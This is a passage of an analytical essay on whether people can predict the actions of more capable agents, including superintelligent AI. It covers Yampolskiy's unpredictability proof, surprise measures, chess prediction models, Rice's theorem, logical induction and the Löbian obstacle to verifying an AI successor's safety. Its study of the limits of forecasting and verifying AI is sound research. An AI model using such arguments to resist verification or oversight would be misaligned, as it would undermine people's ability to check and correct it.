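Kennaway raises a harder case, the thermostat. He says that if he sets his to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely. He can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A heater that switched on and off at random, with the probabilities he would give for each moment, would often leave the room too hot or too cold. As in chess, the outcome depends on how the actions respond to circumstances, which separate forecasts of each action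 leave out. Kennaway concludes that Yudkowsky has described an ordinary feature of all control systems.

He is right, and Yudkowsky accepts much of this in the essay. Yudkowsky calls "intelligence" too narrow a term for these situations and prefers "optimization process", which also covers natural selection. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it. A heated room with a thermostat fits that description.

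But the thermostat's steps are unpredictable for a different reason than Kasparov's moves. Kennaway can't predict when the heating will come on because he lacks information about the room. If he watched a thermometer, he could, since he knows the rule the thermostat follows. A chess player already sees the whole board and still can't predict Kasparov's move, because she can't work out what he can. Only her difficulty comes from facing a more capable agent. The outcome is predictable in both cases, and the thermostat shows that there is nothing mysterious about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps.

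### Outside a closed game

People expect Kasparov to win largely because of his record. Kennaway observes that they know almost nothing about how he wins, but they have seen him defeat ordinary masters and infer that he can do it again. He built that record in chess, which has fixed rules, no hidden information and an agreed list of possible results. A new machine acting in the wider world would have no such record, and those conditions would not hold.

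Other evidence can fill part of the gap. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win without watching it play, because they had written the procedure it used to compare moves, but they needed games to find out how strong it was. The airport passenger may never have ridden with this friend before, but she has long experience of people driving in their home cities. Nobody has comparable experience of superhuman machines operating in the wider world.

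Even in chess, a large enough material advantage can outweigh greater skill. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, by the blogger titotal, describes games against Stockfish in which the engine started without some of its pieces. Removing its queen left titotal with 39 points of material against 30, by the usual point values. Titotal avoided complications and exchanged pieces whenever possible, since trading off all the bishops and knights would turn 39 against 30 into 27 against 18, a larger relative advantage. Titotal won easily. When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, the first four games were split evenly, and when it gave up only a rook, titotal lost about 20 in a row. A forecaster who knew only Stockfish's goal and rating would have wrongly predicted that it would win without its queen.

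One commenter on titotal's essay doubts that greater intelligence would decide a contest in the real world. The commenter argues that a much cleverer meteorologist would struggle to predict the weather a year ahead any better than the commenter could, because that would take absurdly precise knowledge of the world. In a chaotic world, on this view, greater intelligence may help only on average and over a very long time. This is a good reason to reject any general rule that the more capable agent gets what it wants. The argument is weaker when an agent can keep correcting its course, as a driver does at each junction, because small errors then have less chance to build up.

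Roko, a reader of *Optimization*, raised another difference from chess. Two people watching a chess game can both fully describe any possible position, but people living before the singularity may lack the concepts to describe the world after it. Yudkowsky replied that a more capable agent may just be finding new ways to reach familiar goals. A candle-maker of earlier times knew nothing about drawing energy from miles underground, but geothermal power lights people's homes just as candles did. The reply works as long as the forecaster can state the goal in terms she understands, and Yudkowsky explicitly sets aside the cases where she can't.

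To predict an outcome from a goal, a forecaster therefore has to know the goal in enough detail. *Aiming at the Target* notes that if she doesn't know which colour Kasparov is playing, she can't tell whether Black or White will win, which is different from confidently expecting a draw. She also has to know the goal beforehand, since almost any behaviour looks successful if she can choose the goal afterwards.

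We can predict that an intelligent agent will get the outcome it wants only if the agent, with the resources it has, outmatches any opponent. When the agent faces a powerful enemy, Yudkowsky makes the much weaker prediction that it will only lose less badly than a less intelligent agent would.

The forecaster must also limit her description of the outcome to what the goal specifies. "Kasparov will win" is a safe prediction, but she can't say how many moves he will need or which pieces will be left on the board. The passenger can count on catching her flight, but she can't work out from her confidence in the driver which neighbourhoods she will see on the way or how much petrol he will use.

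## The argument that a smarter agent's actions cannot be predicted

Vinge's principle, as Arbital states it, is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. A weak chess player, for example, has trouble naming a grandmaster's next move. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

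The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the same idea into a proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, and shows that this leads to an absurd result. Broken into steps, the proof runs as follows:

1. A person who can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions can make the same decisions.
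2. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
4. Therefore, no person can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.

The conclusion applies even to a person who knows the superintelligence's ultimate goals. It follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, two ideas about the limits of predicting computer programs, but his proof doesn't use either.

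### Copying a decision and finding it

Someone can know what an agent will decide without being able to decide as well as it does. Suppose a clerk at an airline finds next year's confidential plan on the photocopier. She can predict which routes the airline will open and drop, and she may be right every time, even though she couldn't have written the plan or run the airline herself.

She can predict what the managers will do only while they follow the plan. If a rival cuts its fares in March and they have to improvise, she knows no more than anyone else. To run the airline as well as they do, she would have to know what they would decide in every situation that might come up. Someone who knew that could run it by working out each morning what the managers would do. Similarly, a printout of Deep Blue's moves from one game won't help a chess player whose opponent replies differently, but a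 reliable method for predicting its move in any position would make her a superhuman player.

On Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is based only on performance, such a person would be as smart as the agent she predicts, however she arrives at her predictions. Someone who thinks intelligence also requires understanding could disagree, but would still have to admit that the predictor could match the agent's results.

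The proof therefore rules out only a person who could predict what the agent would do in any situation. Someone might still foresee everything the agent actually does, for example by reading a leaked plan. A superintelligence that honestly announced each step would also be easy to predict, though people would need some reason to trust the announcements.

### Predicting with a machine's help

Arbital says that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid", a condition that Yampolskiy's proof leaves out. A reader of the page asks whether people could also predict the moves with pencil and paper, by working through every computation that Deep Blue performs. The reader suspects that Deep Blue is merely faster than humans, and that its moves are unpredictable to them only when there is a time limit.

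Whether a person can predict a program's move depends on how much time she has. If the program examines 100 million positions in a second and she checks one per second, she needs more than three years to reproduce one second of the program's search. In the three minutes or so she has for a move, the program is the more capable player and she can't predict it. With unlimited time and paper, she could work out its move, but she could also play as well as it does. Vinge's principle, that a person can't predict the actions of a more capable agent, holds in both cases as long as she has the same time and equipment for predicting the program's move as for choosing her own.

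A faster method is to run a copy of the program. If the copy receives the same inputs as the original and neither makes random choices, the copy will show the original's next move in advance. A defender of the principle can reply that the predictor is now the person together with the copy, and that this pair plays chess as well as Deep Blue. That reply saves the principle but makes it much less worrying, because an engineer can still use a copy to find out what her machine will do next.

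Copies are harder to use for prediction outside a closed game, because the engineer may not have the inputs that the original will receive. She can give a copy of a chess program the same position as the original, but she can't give a copy of a trading program tomorrow's market. The copy is also as capable as the original. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, point out that a controller with the same structure as a dangerous AI system may need to be predicted just as much as the system itself. They cite the good regulator theorem, which holds that anything controlling a system subject to random disturbances must mirror that system's structure. Their argument concerns the danger of running such a predictor and doesn't show that its predictions would be wrong.

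### How many actions must surprise us

Yampolskiy's conclusion is weaker than it may sound. According to the subtitle of the published version of *Unpredictability of AI*, "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent" is impossible. This claim holds even if only one prediction is wrong. Yampolskiy says that statistical prediction can still be better than random, although he expects it to be especially limited for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain.

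A high rate of success on single steps is compatible with failure on the whole. Suppose a forecaster has a 95 per cent chance of correctly predicting each step of a 40-step plan, and that an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more likely. On average, she gets 38 steps right. Her chance of getting the entire plan right is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13 per cent. To have an even chance of predicting the entire plan, she would need to be right more than 98 per cent of the time at each step. Which figure matters depends on her purpose. Someone who wants to know roughly what a machine will be doing all week should be happy with 38 out of 40. Someone who wants to stop it from doing one particular thing may not be, because that thing could be among the two steps she missed.

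Many of a superior agent's actions are easy to predict. When a novice takes a grandmaster's queen, she can usually foresee that he will take her queen in return if he can, and she can be certain of his move when he has only one legal move. Yampolskiy gives IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as an example of a system whose developers didn't always know what it would do. But a viewer who knows the answer to a question can usually predict Watson's answer.

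An examination shows how many surprises the argument really requires. A machine answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, where each question has one right answer. The best that a certain student can score, by any method, is 80. Suppose that, under the same conditions, she could correctly predict 90 of the machine's answers. At most two of those 90 would be among the machine's mistakes, so she could hand in her predictions and score at least 88. That contradicts the assumption that 80 is her best score. By the same reasoning, she can predict no more than 82 of the machine's answers. In general,

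$$\text{answers she fails to predict} \;\ge\; \text{the machine's score} - \text{her best score}$$

which here is 98 − 80 = 18. This is Yampolskiy's argument with scores in place of a general notion of being smart, and it needs no superintelligence. If the student could score 97, the argument would guarantee only one unpredicted answer. If she could score no more than 10, it would guarantee 88.

The formula also shows why the domain matters. If a person already plays a game perfectly, as many people do tic-tac-toe, the difference in scores is zero and the argument doesn't guarantee that she will be surprised. Her opponent's move may still surprise her without worsening her result, because several moves can be equally good. For example, every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw if both players play perfectly afterwards, so she can't deduce from her opponent's skill which one he will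 choose.

### Two ways to measure surprise

To say how unpredictable an agent is, a forecaster needs a measure that also works when she gives probabilities instead of naming a single action. The usual choice is surprisal, or Shannon surprise, which *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) defines as the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened. In bits,

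$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p$$

An action she thought 50 per cent likely carries 1 bit of surprisal when it happens. One she thought 5 per cent likely carries 4.3 bits, and one she thought 95 per cent likely carries 0.074 bits. Surprisals add up over a series of steps, so 40 steps that each had a probability of 95 per cent carry 2.96 bits in total, which corresponds to the same 13 per cent probability.

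Yampolskiy proposes a different measure, Bayesian surprise. It considers how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs, however likely she thought it was. If *π* is the probability she gives to each hypothesis *h* before the observation and *π′* the probability she gives it afterwards, then

$$\text{Bayesian surprise} = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(h)}{\pi'(h)}$$

The measures differ for the queen sacrifice that the observer thought 2 per cent likely. Its surprisal is 5.6 bits, whether the strong player or the random one makes it. If the strong player's move leaves the observer 90 per cent sure that the sacrifice wins, its Bayesian surprise is about 3.1 bits. The random player's move doesn't change her opinion of the position, so its Bayesian surprise is zero.

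Bayesian surprise therefore captures something that Yampolskiy wants and surprisal misses. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is nothing like noise.

However, Bayesian surprise can mislead as a measure of how predictable an agent is, because it depends on which beliefs the observer counts and tends to fade with experience. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) explains that as data accumulate, each new observation changes an observer's beliefs less, so the measure can overlook rare but meaningful anomalies. Someone who has watched an engine play 10,000 games learns almost nothing about the engine from the next one. If she counts only her beliefs about the engine, her Bayesian surprise has fallen nearly to zero, but she is no better than before at predicting its moves. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) also shows that surprisal alone doesn't determine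 Bayesian surprise. Surprisal is the better measure of whether people can foresee an agent's actions.

### Weaker players are hard to predict too

Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The examination partly supports this, because the minimum number of unpredicted answers rises with the difference in scores. But the actual number can be higher, and surprise can have other causes.

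Suppose the student who can score 80 also tries to predict a classmate who guesses every answer at random from four options. She knows far more than he does, but she can expect to predict only 25 of his answers. She would find the more capable machine, which scores 98, much easier to predict, because on most questions she can work out the right answer and expect the machine to give it.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports something similar in real chess players. The best chess programs predicted human moves poorly. Weakening them in the natural ways didn't solve the problem, because the weakened programs didn't play like humans of any particular level and made different mistakes. The researchers therefore built Maia, a program they could tune to match human play at a chosen skill level. They trained it on a huge number of games between people on the website Lichess,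 and it predicts a move without searching through possible continuations.

*Maia-2* (2024) tested two versions of Maia, one for players rated about 1100, who are fairly weak, and one for players rated about 1900, who are strong amateurs. Each predicted moves well at its own level but was substantially less accurate at other levels. Maia-2, a single model that takes both players' skill into account, was more accurate than the two older versions for almost every pairing of skill levels.

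All three models also predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. The paper's explanation is that people generally try to avoid mistakes, so their bad moves are more random than their good ones. This gives some support to the reader of Yudkowsky who thought Kasparov would struggle to predict a weak opponent's moves.

These results don't contradict Vinge's principle, which is only that a less capable predictor will fail. They also don't show that weak players are unpredictable in principle, because standard engines were designed to find the best move rather than to predict what a weak player would do. Better methods may improve prediction. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) takes Maia as its baseline and reports a 25 per cent improvement from an approach that, unlike Maia, explicitly models how players think.

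But the results are evidence against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb. If surprise depended only on the intelligence gap, beginners should be the easiest players for a program that outclasses every human to predict. Playing well and predicting other players are partly separate skills, and a forecaster can be surprised because she lacks skill at prediction.

Surprising behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a machine is more capable than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI system that searches possibilities humans have trouble exploring. People might be unable to foresee its strategies even if it were less competent than they are overall. Arbital suggests viewing most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things as examples of this.

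### Predicting an invention

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that one agent is smarter than another. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of human history. As the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper thought it obvious that people can't anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow.

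The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this with an example from Popper. A man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The man struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years.

This argument resembles Yampolskiy's, since in both, predicting a chess move or an invention in enough detail means coming up with it. But this one applies even when the forecaster is as capable as the inventor. The Stone Age man may be as clever as whoever would have invented the wheel, and physicists can't write down next century's theories even if the people who discover them will be no more able than they are. If a superintelligence's plan relied on a device that nobody had yet thought of, a forecaster couldn't describe that step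 in full without first designing the device. The same would be true of a brilliant human engineer's plan.

MacIntyre limits the argument to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines before anyone had built a successful aeroplane, because he could combine the idea of a bird with the idea of a machine. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives a similar example: some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. A prediction can be right in outline long before anyone can supply the details, and a forecaster may need only the outline.

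Mises Wire's own objection is that Popper's conclusion is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it yet, but that doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an examination, because it is impossible to know the answers to questions you don't know the answers to. His reason is true, but the examination may contain no such questions. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some of his critics, but also argues that Popper's case rests on a weak form of the historicism he attacks.

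The same objection applies to Yampolskiy's proof, which defines a superintelligence as smarter than any person. A definition can't show that such a machine will ever exist, or how far ahead of people it would be on any given task. Unlike the professor's remark, though, the argument is useful once somebody has independently measured an agent's superiority. Nobody had to predict individual moves or answers to learn Deep Blue's match score or the machine's 98 out of 100.

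MacIntyre also considers people's predictions of their own decisions. His example is a chess player who knows from experience that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. While he is still deciding whether to move his knight or his bishop, he hears that his brother faced the same position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but not which piece he will move.

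Whether an action is predictable can therefore depend on how the forecaster describes it. Deep Blue's programmers could always correctly predict that it would choose the move its search rated highest, but they couldn't identify that move without doing the search. Vinge's principle concerns descriptions specific enough for a person to play the move.

### Whether unpredictable means unsafe

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible, though he thinks people can still make AI safer. The impossibility doesn't follow from his proof. Before a game, Deep Blue's programmers couldn't say which moves it would make, but if its move generator was correct, they could be certain that every move would be legal. That is a prediction about all the actions of a more capable agent, and it doesn't help anybody play chess. If people could describe safe behaviour as precisely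 as the rules of chess describe legal moves, the proof would give them no reason to think that a superintelligence must sometimes behave unsafely.

Arbital draws the opposite lesson from Vinge's principle. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. It therefore has to reason in general terms about whatever actions the successor might take, because it can't check them one by one. The same is true of humans designing superhuman machines.

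Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no algorithm can predict with certainty whether a sufficiently intelligent AI system's behaviour will stay within some acceptable set of outcomes. They say such an algorithm would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run it on itself and know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think no intelligent agent can know this, because the only way to reach the result is to weigh the reasons.

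They concede that this does not rule out probabilistic prediction. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, and one author is fairly sure, without having thought about it in detail, of not having ice cream for dinner. Because the stakes are so high, they want any probabilistic forecast to have a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to get one for the kind of system likely to show general intelligence.

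An agent can know one feature of a decision before knowing what the decision will be. Someone who hasn't yet decided what to cook for her guests can still be certain that she won't poison them. MacIntyre's chess player could likewise be sure, while still making up his mind, that his move would be legal and even that it would match his brother's. To rule out a safety algorithm, the essay would have to show that an intelligent agent can't be certain of any important feature of its future choices, and the intuition that deliberation has no shortcuts doesn't establish that.

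## What logic and computability say about forecasting a stronger reasoner

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their claim about safety algorithms on an intuition about deliberation. Logicians and computer scientists have proved firmer limits on prediction, some of which apply to anything that runs a program. They have also proved that a limited reasoner can make good forecasts about calculations it doesn't have time to do.

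### No general test for what programs do

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a particular way, provided that some programs behave that way and others don't. Behavior here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not how its code is written.

Suppose, for example, that an engineer had a checker that could tell whether any given program ever prints the number 7. She could then find out whether any program *M* ever stops by writing a new program, *N*, that runs *M* and prints 7 if *M* finishes. *N* prints 7 exactly when *M* stops, so checking *N* would tell her whether *M* stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. A similar construction works for every other property of this kind.

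The theorem excludes only a method that works for all programs. We can tell, for example, that a program with no print instruction will never print 7. An engineer could use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that there are fundamental limits to verifying that a particular piece of code will always behave as desired, unless we run it. Rice's theorem gives no such limit for a particular piece of code. Running the code may not help, because a program that has run for a year without printing 7 could still print it the next day.

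The theorem also applies only to questions with no deadline. The engineer can find out whether a program will print 7 on a given input within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Most forecasts people want about machines have some deadline, although running the program until then may take too long to be useful.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes, unlike the coin that someone turns over every minute, can't be predicted with a shortcut. To learn the state of such a process after a million steps, a forecaster has to go through all million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility.

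His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour at the next step depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some quickly settle down or repeat themselves, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram inferred from numerical experiments that most of the complicated ones are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that, to their knowledge, only rule 110 has been proven irreducible. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row.

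The definition is also somewhat loose. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, note that it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. They therefore treat a system as irreducible when it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can reliably predict its outcome in finite time.

Irreducibility and Rice's theorem both concern the worst case. Rule 110 is irreducible, but a row that starts entirely white stays white forever. Neither result depends on superior intelligence, since rule 110 is a table with eight entries and the program *N* only runs another program. Both results also limit a superintelligence as much as they limit us. It couldn't build the engineer's checker, and it would have no shortcut through an irreducible process, though it might run the process on a faster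 computer.

### How complex a predictor must be

Shane Legg, one of the two authors of the definition of intelligence based on performance, proved a result that does compare a predictor with what it predicts. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that see the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity *K* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that does the same job. Legg shows that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

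$$K(p) \;\ge\; n - c$$

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *n*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time and data.

The proof uses a contrary sequence, in which each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Take a predictor that guesses 0 first and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat. Its contrary sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple pattern, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A program can generate a contrary sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses, which takes only a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, its contrary sequence must be more complex than *n*, because the predictor can't learn it. The predictor's own complexity must therefore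 be at least about *n*. Guessing at random doesn't solve the problem, because each symbol in the sequence can be whichever one the predictor is less likely to guess.

Complexity in this sense is different from capability. Given unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by examining every line of play to the end. The theorem also concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence begins with a billion random symbols and then continues with only 0s, a program that always guesses 0 will learn it.

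Legg also proves that the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. Any program that generates one must, again and again, take at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the *n*th symbol, which is about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth symbol. No real machine could take that many steps to act, so one fixed and fairly simple predictor could learn the sequence of actions of any real machine that nothing outside it affected. But nobody could use that predictor, because it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. For real machines, computing time therefore limits prediction more than the theorem does.

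Legg also showed that people might have a powerful predictor without being able to prove it. Every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold. For any level above the threshold, there are predictors that learn everything up to that level, but nobody can use the system to prove that a given predictor is one of them. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, or about 125 characters of text. He concludes that people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

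### Forecasts with less detail

Wolfram's argument concerns exact forecasts. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a forecaster who wanted less detail could find a shortcut after all. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of *N*, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a rule that the coarse cells would follow. If *f* is one step of the original automaton, *P* the translation into coarse cells and *g* one step of the new rule, they required that

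$$P\big(f^{\,Nt}(a)\big) = g^{\,t}\big(P(a)\big)$$

for every starting row *a* and every number of coarse steps *t*. In other words, running the original automaton and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring the start and then running the coarse rule. They allowed no approximation.

Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, which was black only if all three of its cells were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier, so black patches shrink from both ends. Suppose a patch of 30 black cells lines up with the blocks. It makes ten coarse cells and loses two at each coarse step, so it is gone after five coarse steps, or 15 original steps. A forecaster can be certain of this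 without being able to predict the colour of any single cell around the patch.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether they failed with the other 16 only because they lacked computing power. But a coarse version isn't necessarily easier to predict than the original, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the simple coarse version they found for it captures only the fact that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this may seem trivial, and offer as a better example a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik left part of its table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, and found a four-colour coarse version in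 which nothing ever changes. This version represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity among them.

A system can therefore be easy to predict in outline even when its details are impossible to predict and it has no goal that would explain the outline. But Israeli and Goldenfeld found that each automaton allows only certain coarse descriptions, so a forecaster can't freely choose which coarse facts to predict. Whether a machine will hurt anyone may not be one of the facts that stay predictable.

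### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

A forecaster who can't find a shortcut can still give probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output. Someone may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The weaker chess player is unsure for the second reason.

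Standard probability theory does not allow this second kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of the rules. Garrabrant and colleagues replace that requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls their method the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logical facts.

 

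The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Every day the reasoner sets prices, traders buy and sell at them, and a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof arrived on day 100. A trader who bought one share a day would have risked at most $50 by then and would earn 50 cents a day for ever afterwards, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard.

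Their best-known example concerns digits of π so late that the reasoner can't compute them in time. Let *φₙ* be the statement that the *n*th digit on a list of such digits is a 7. If no fast strategy can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be 7, then the probability *Pₙ* that the inductor assigns on day *n* satisfies

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\varphi_n) = \frac{1}{10}$$

If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying shares. One share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would make an average profit of 2 cents a share, and the total would grow without limit. The 10 per cent probability reflects what this reasoner can't calculate, since the digits are completely determined and a reasoner with enough computing power would know each one.

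A logical inductor can do better than this when there is a pattern to find. Suppose a program takes years to produce each output, but the output is always 0, 1 or 2. The inductor eventually becomes nearly certain that each new output will be one of these, long before the program finishes computing it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. Once enough of them have turned out to be true, Hardy can trust new ones whose proofs are far beyond him. An inductor can similarly learn which programs will stop, provided that a fast method generates the list of programs and that each one either stops or provably doesn't. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, which rules out a method that is always right about every program.

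The inductor also stays calibrated on Legg's contrary sequence, but its forecasts there are no more informative than a coin toss. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements that are true exactly when the inductor gives them a probability below 50 per cent. Its probabilities for these statements approach 50 per cent so closely that no fast trading algorithm can predict whether they will be above or below it.

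Even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated for long periods. In another of their examples, statements come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every statement in a batch depends on the same unpredictable digit. A reasoner who gives each statement a probability of 50 per cent is doing as well as she can, yet she may see a billion true statements in a row. Forecasters would have the same problem with a machine whose behaviour all depended on one hidden fact, because a long record of good behaviour would count as little more than one observation.

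The guarantees hold only in the limit. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the probabilities for the digits of π stay within that margin, but no general method can calculate when that day is. The inductor would still satisfy the definition if its probabilities for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They have shown that a limited reasoner can in principle learn to forecast computations it can't carry out, but not that people will learn to forecast any particular machine in time.

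### Approving a successor's actions unseen

A designer has an advantage over other forecasters because she can choose which machine to build. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning that lets an agent trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently without predicting exactly what that self will do. The same problem arises when an agent builds a separate successor. Similarly, people planning a drive through a new city choose the roads in advance and trust themselves to work out the details when they get there.

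Standard decision theory is poorly suited to forecasting a stronger reasoner because it assumes that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Such an agent could know that its future self would act rationally only if it also knew which actions that self would choose.

A proof can avoid the difficulty by covering all the actions at once. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to control the gates of a dam. From its code, she proves that it never moves the gates to a setting that fails a certain test. From the physics of the river, she proves that every setting that passes the test keeps the water below the flood level. She can then conclude that

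$$\forall a\;\big(\text{the machine chooses } a \;\rightarrow\; a \text{ is safe}\big)$$

where ∀*a* means "for every action *a*". She hasn't listed the settings or worked out which one the machine will choose on a given day. Arbital expresses this as a rule that designers should mention a successor's specific actions "only inside of quantifiers", which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

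The test also restricts the machine. If the machine finds a setting that is safe for a reason the engineer never thought of, the setting may fail her test, and she loses some of the benefit of having built something more capable than herself. She could instead let the machine choose any setting it can prove safe, but then she has to be able to trust its proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Trusting those proofs turns out to be difficult even when the successor reasons exactly as its designer does. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "the system can prove *P*". For any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and any statement *P*,

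$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \;\rightarrow\; \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that *P* is true if it is provable, then it can already prove *P*. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove that 0 = 1 is true if it is provable, and by the theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose an AI system designs a successor, and both accept the same proofs. The designer can establish that the successor will act only when it has proved the action safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, the designer must also prove that a proof of safety guarantees safety. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would therefore have to check the actions one by one instead of relying on the successor's proofs. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

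The designer can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that accepts fewer proofs. A system *T₀* can be extended to *T₁* by adding an axiom that everything *T₀* proves is true. Adding the same axiom about *T₁* gives *T₂*, and adding it about *T₂* gives *T₃*. An agent that reasons with *T₃* can approve a successor that uses *T₂*, which can approve one that uses *T₁*, and so on down to *T₀*. Each generation has to rely on a weaker system than the one before, even though successors are meant to be more capable.

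The obstacle is to certainty through proof, and it would arise even if the successor were an exact copy, so it doesn't show that more capable machines are especially untrustworthy or that people can't have good reasons to trust one. Passengers trust pilots without proof. However, giving up the demand for reasons creates a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button someday. If it simply trusts its future self to press it, it can put the task off until tomorrow, when it will reason the same way, and so it never presses the button.

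Logical induction partly avoids these problems. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor working from consistent axioms learns to be nearly certain that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent at every length. It also learns to match its current estimates to those it expects to make later. Its trust in its own reasoning comes from experience, so it doesn't need the proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

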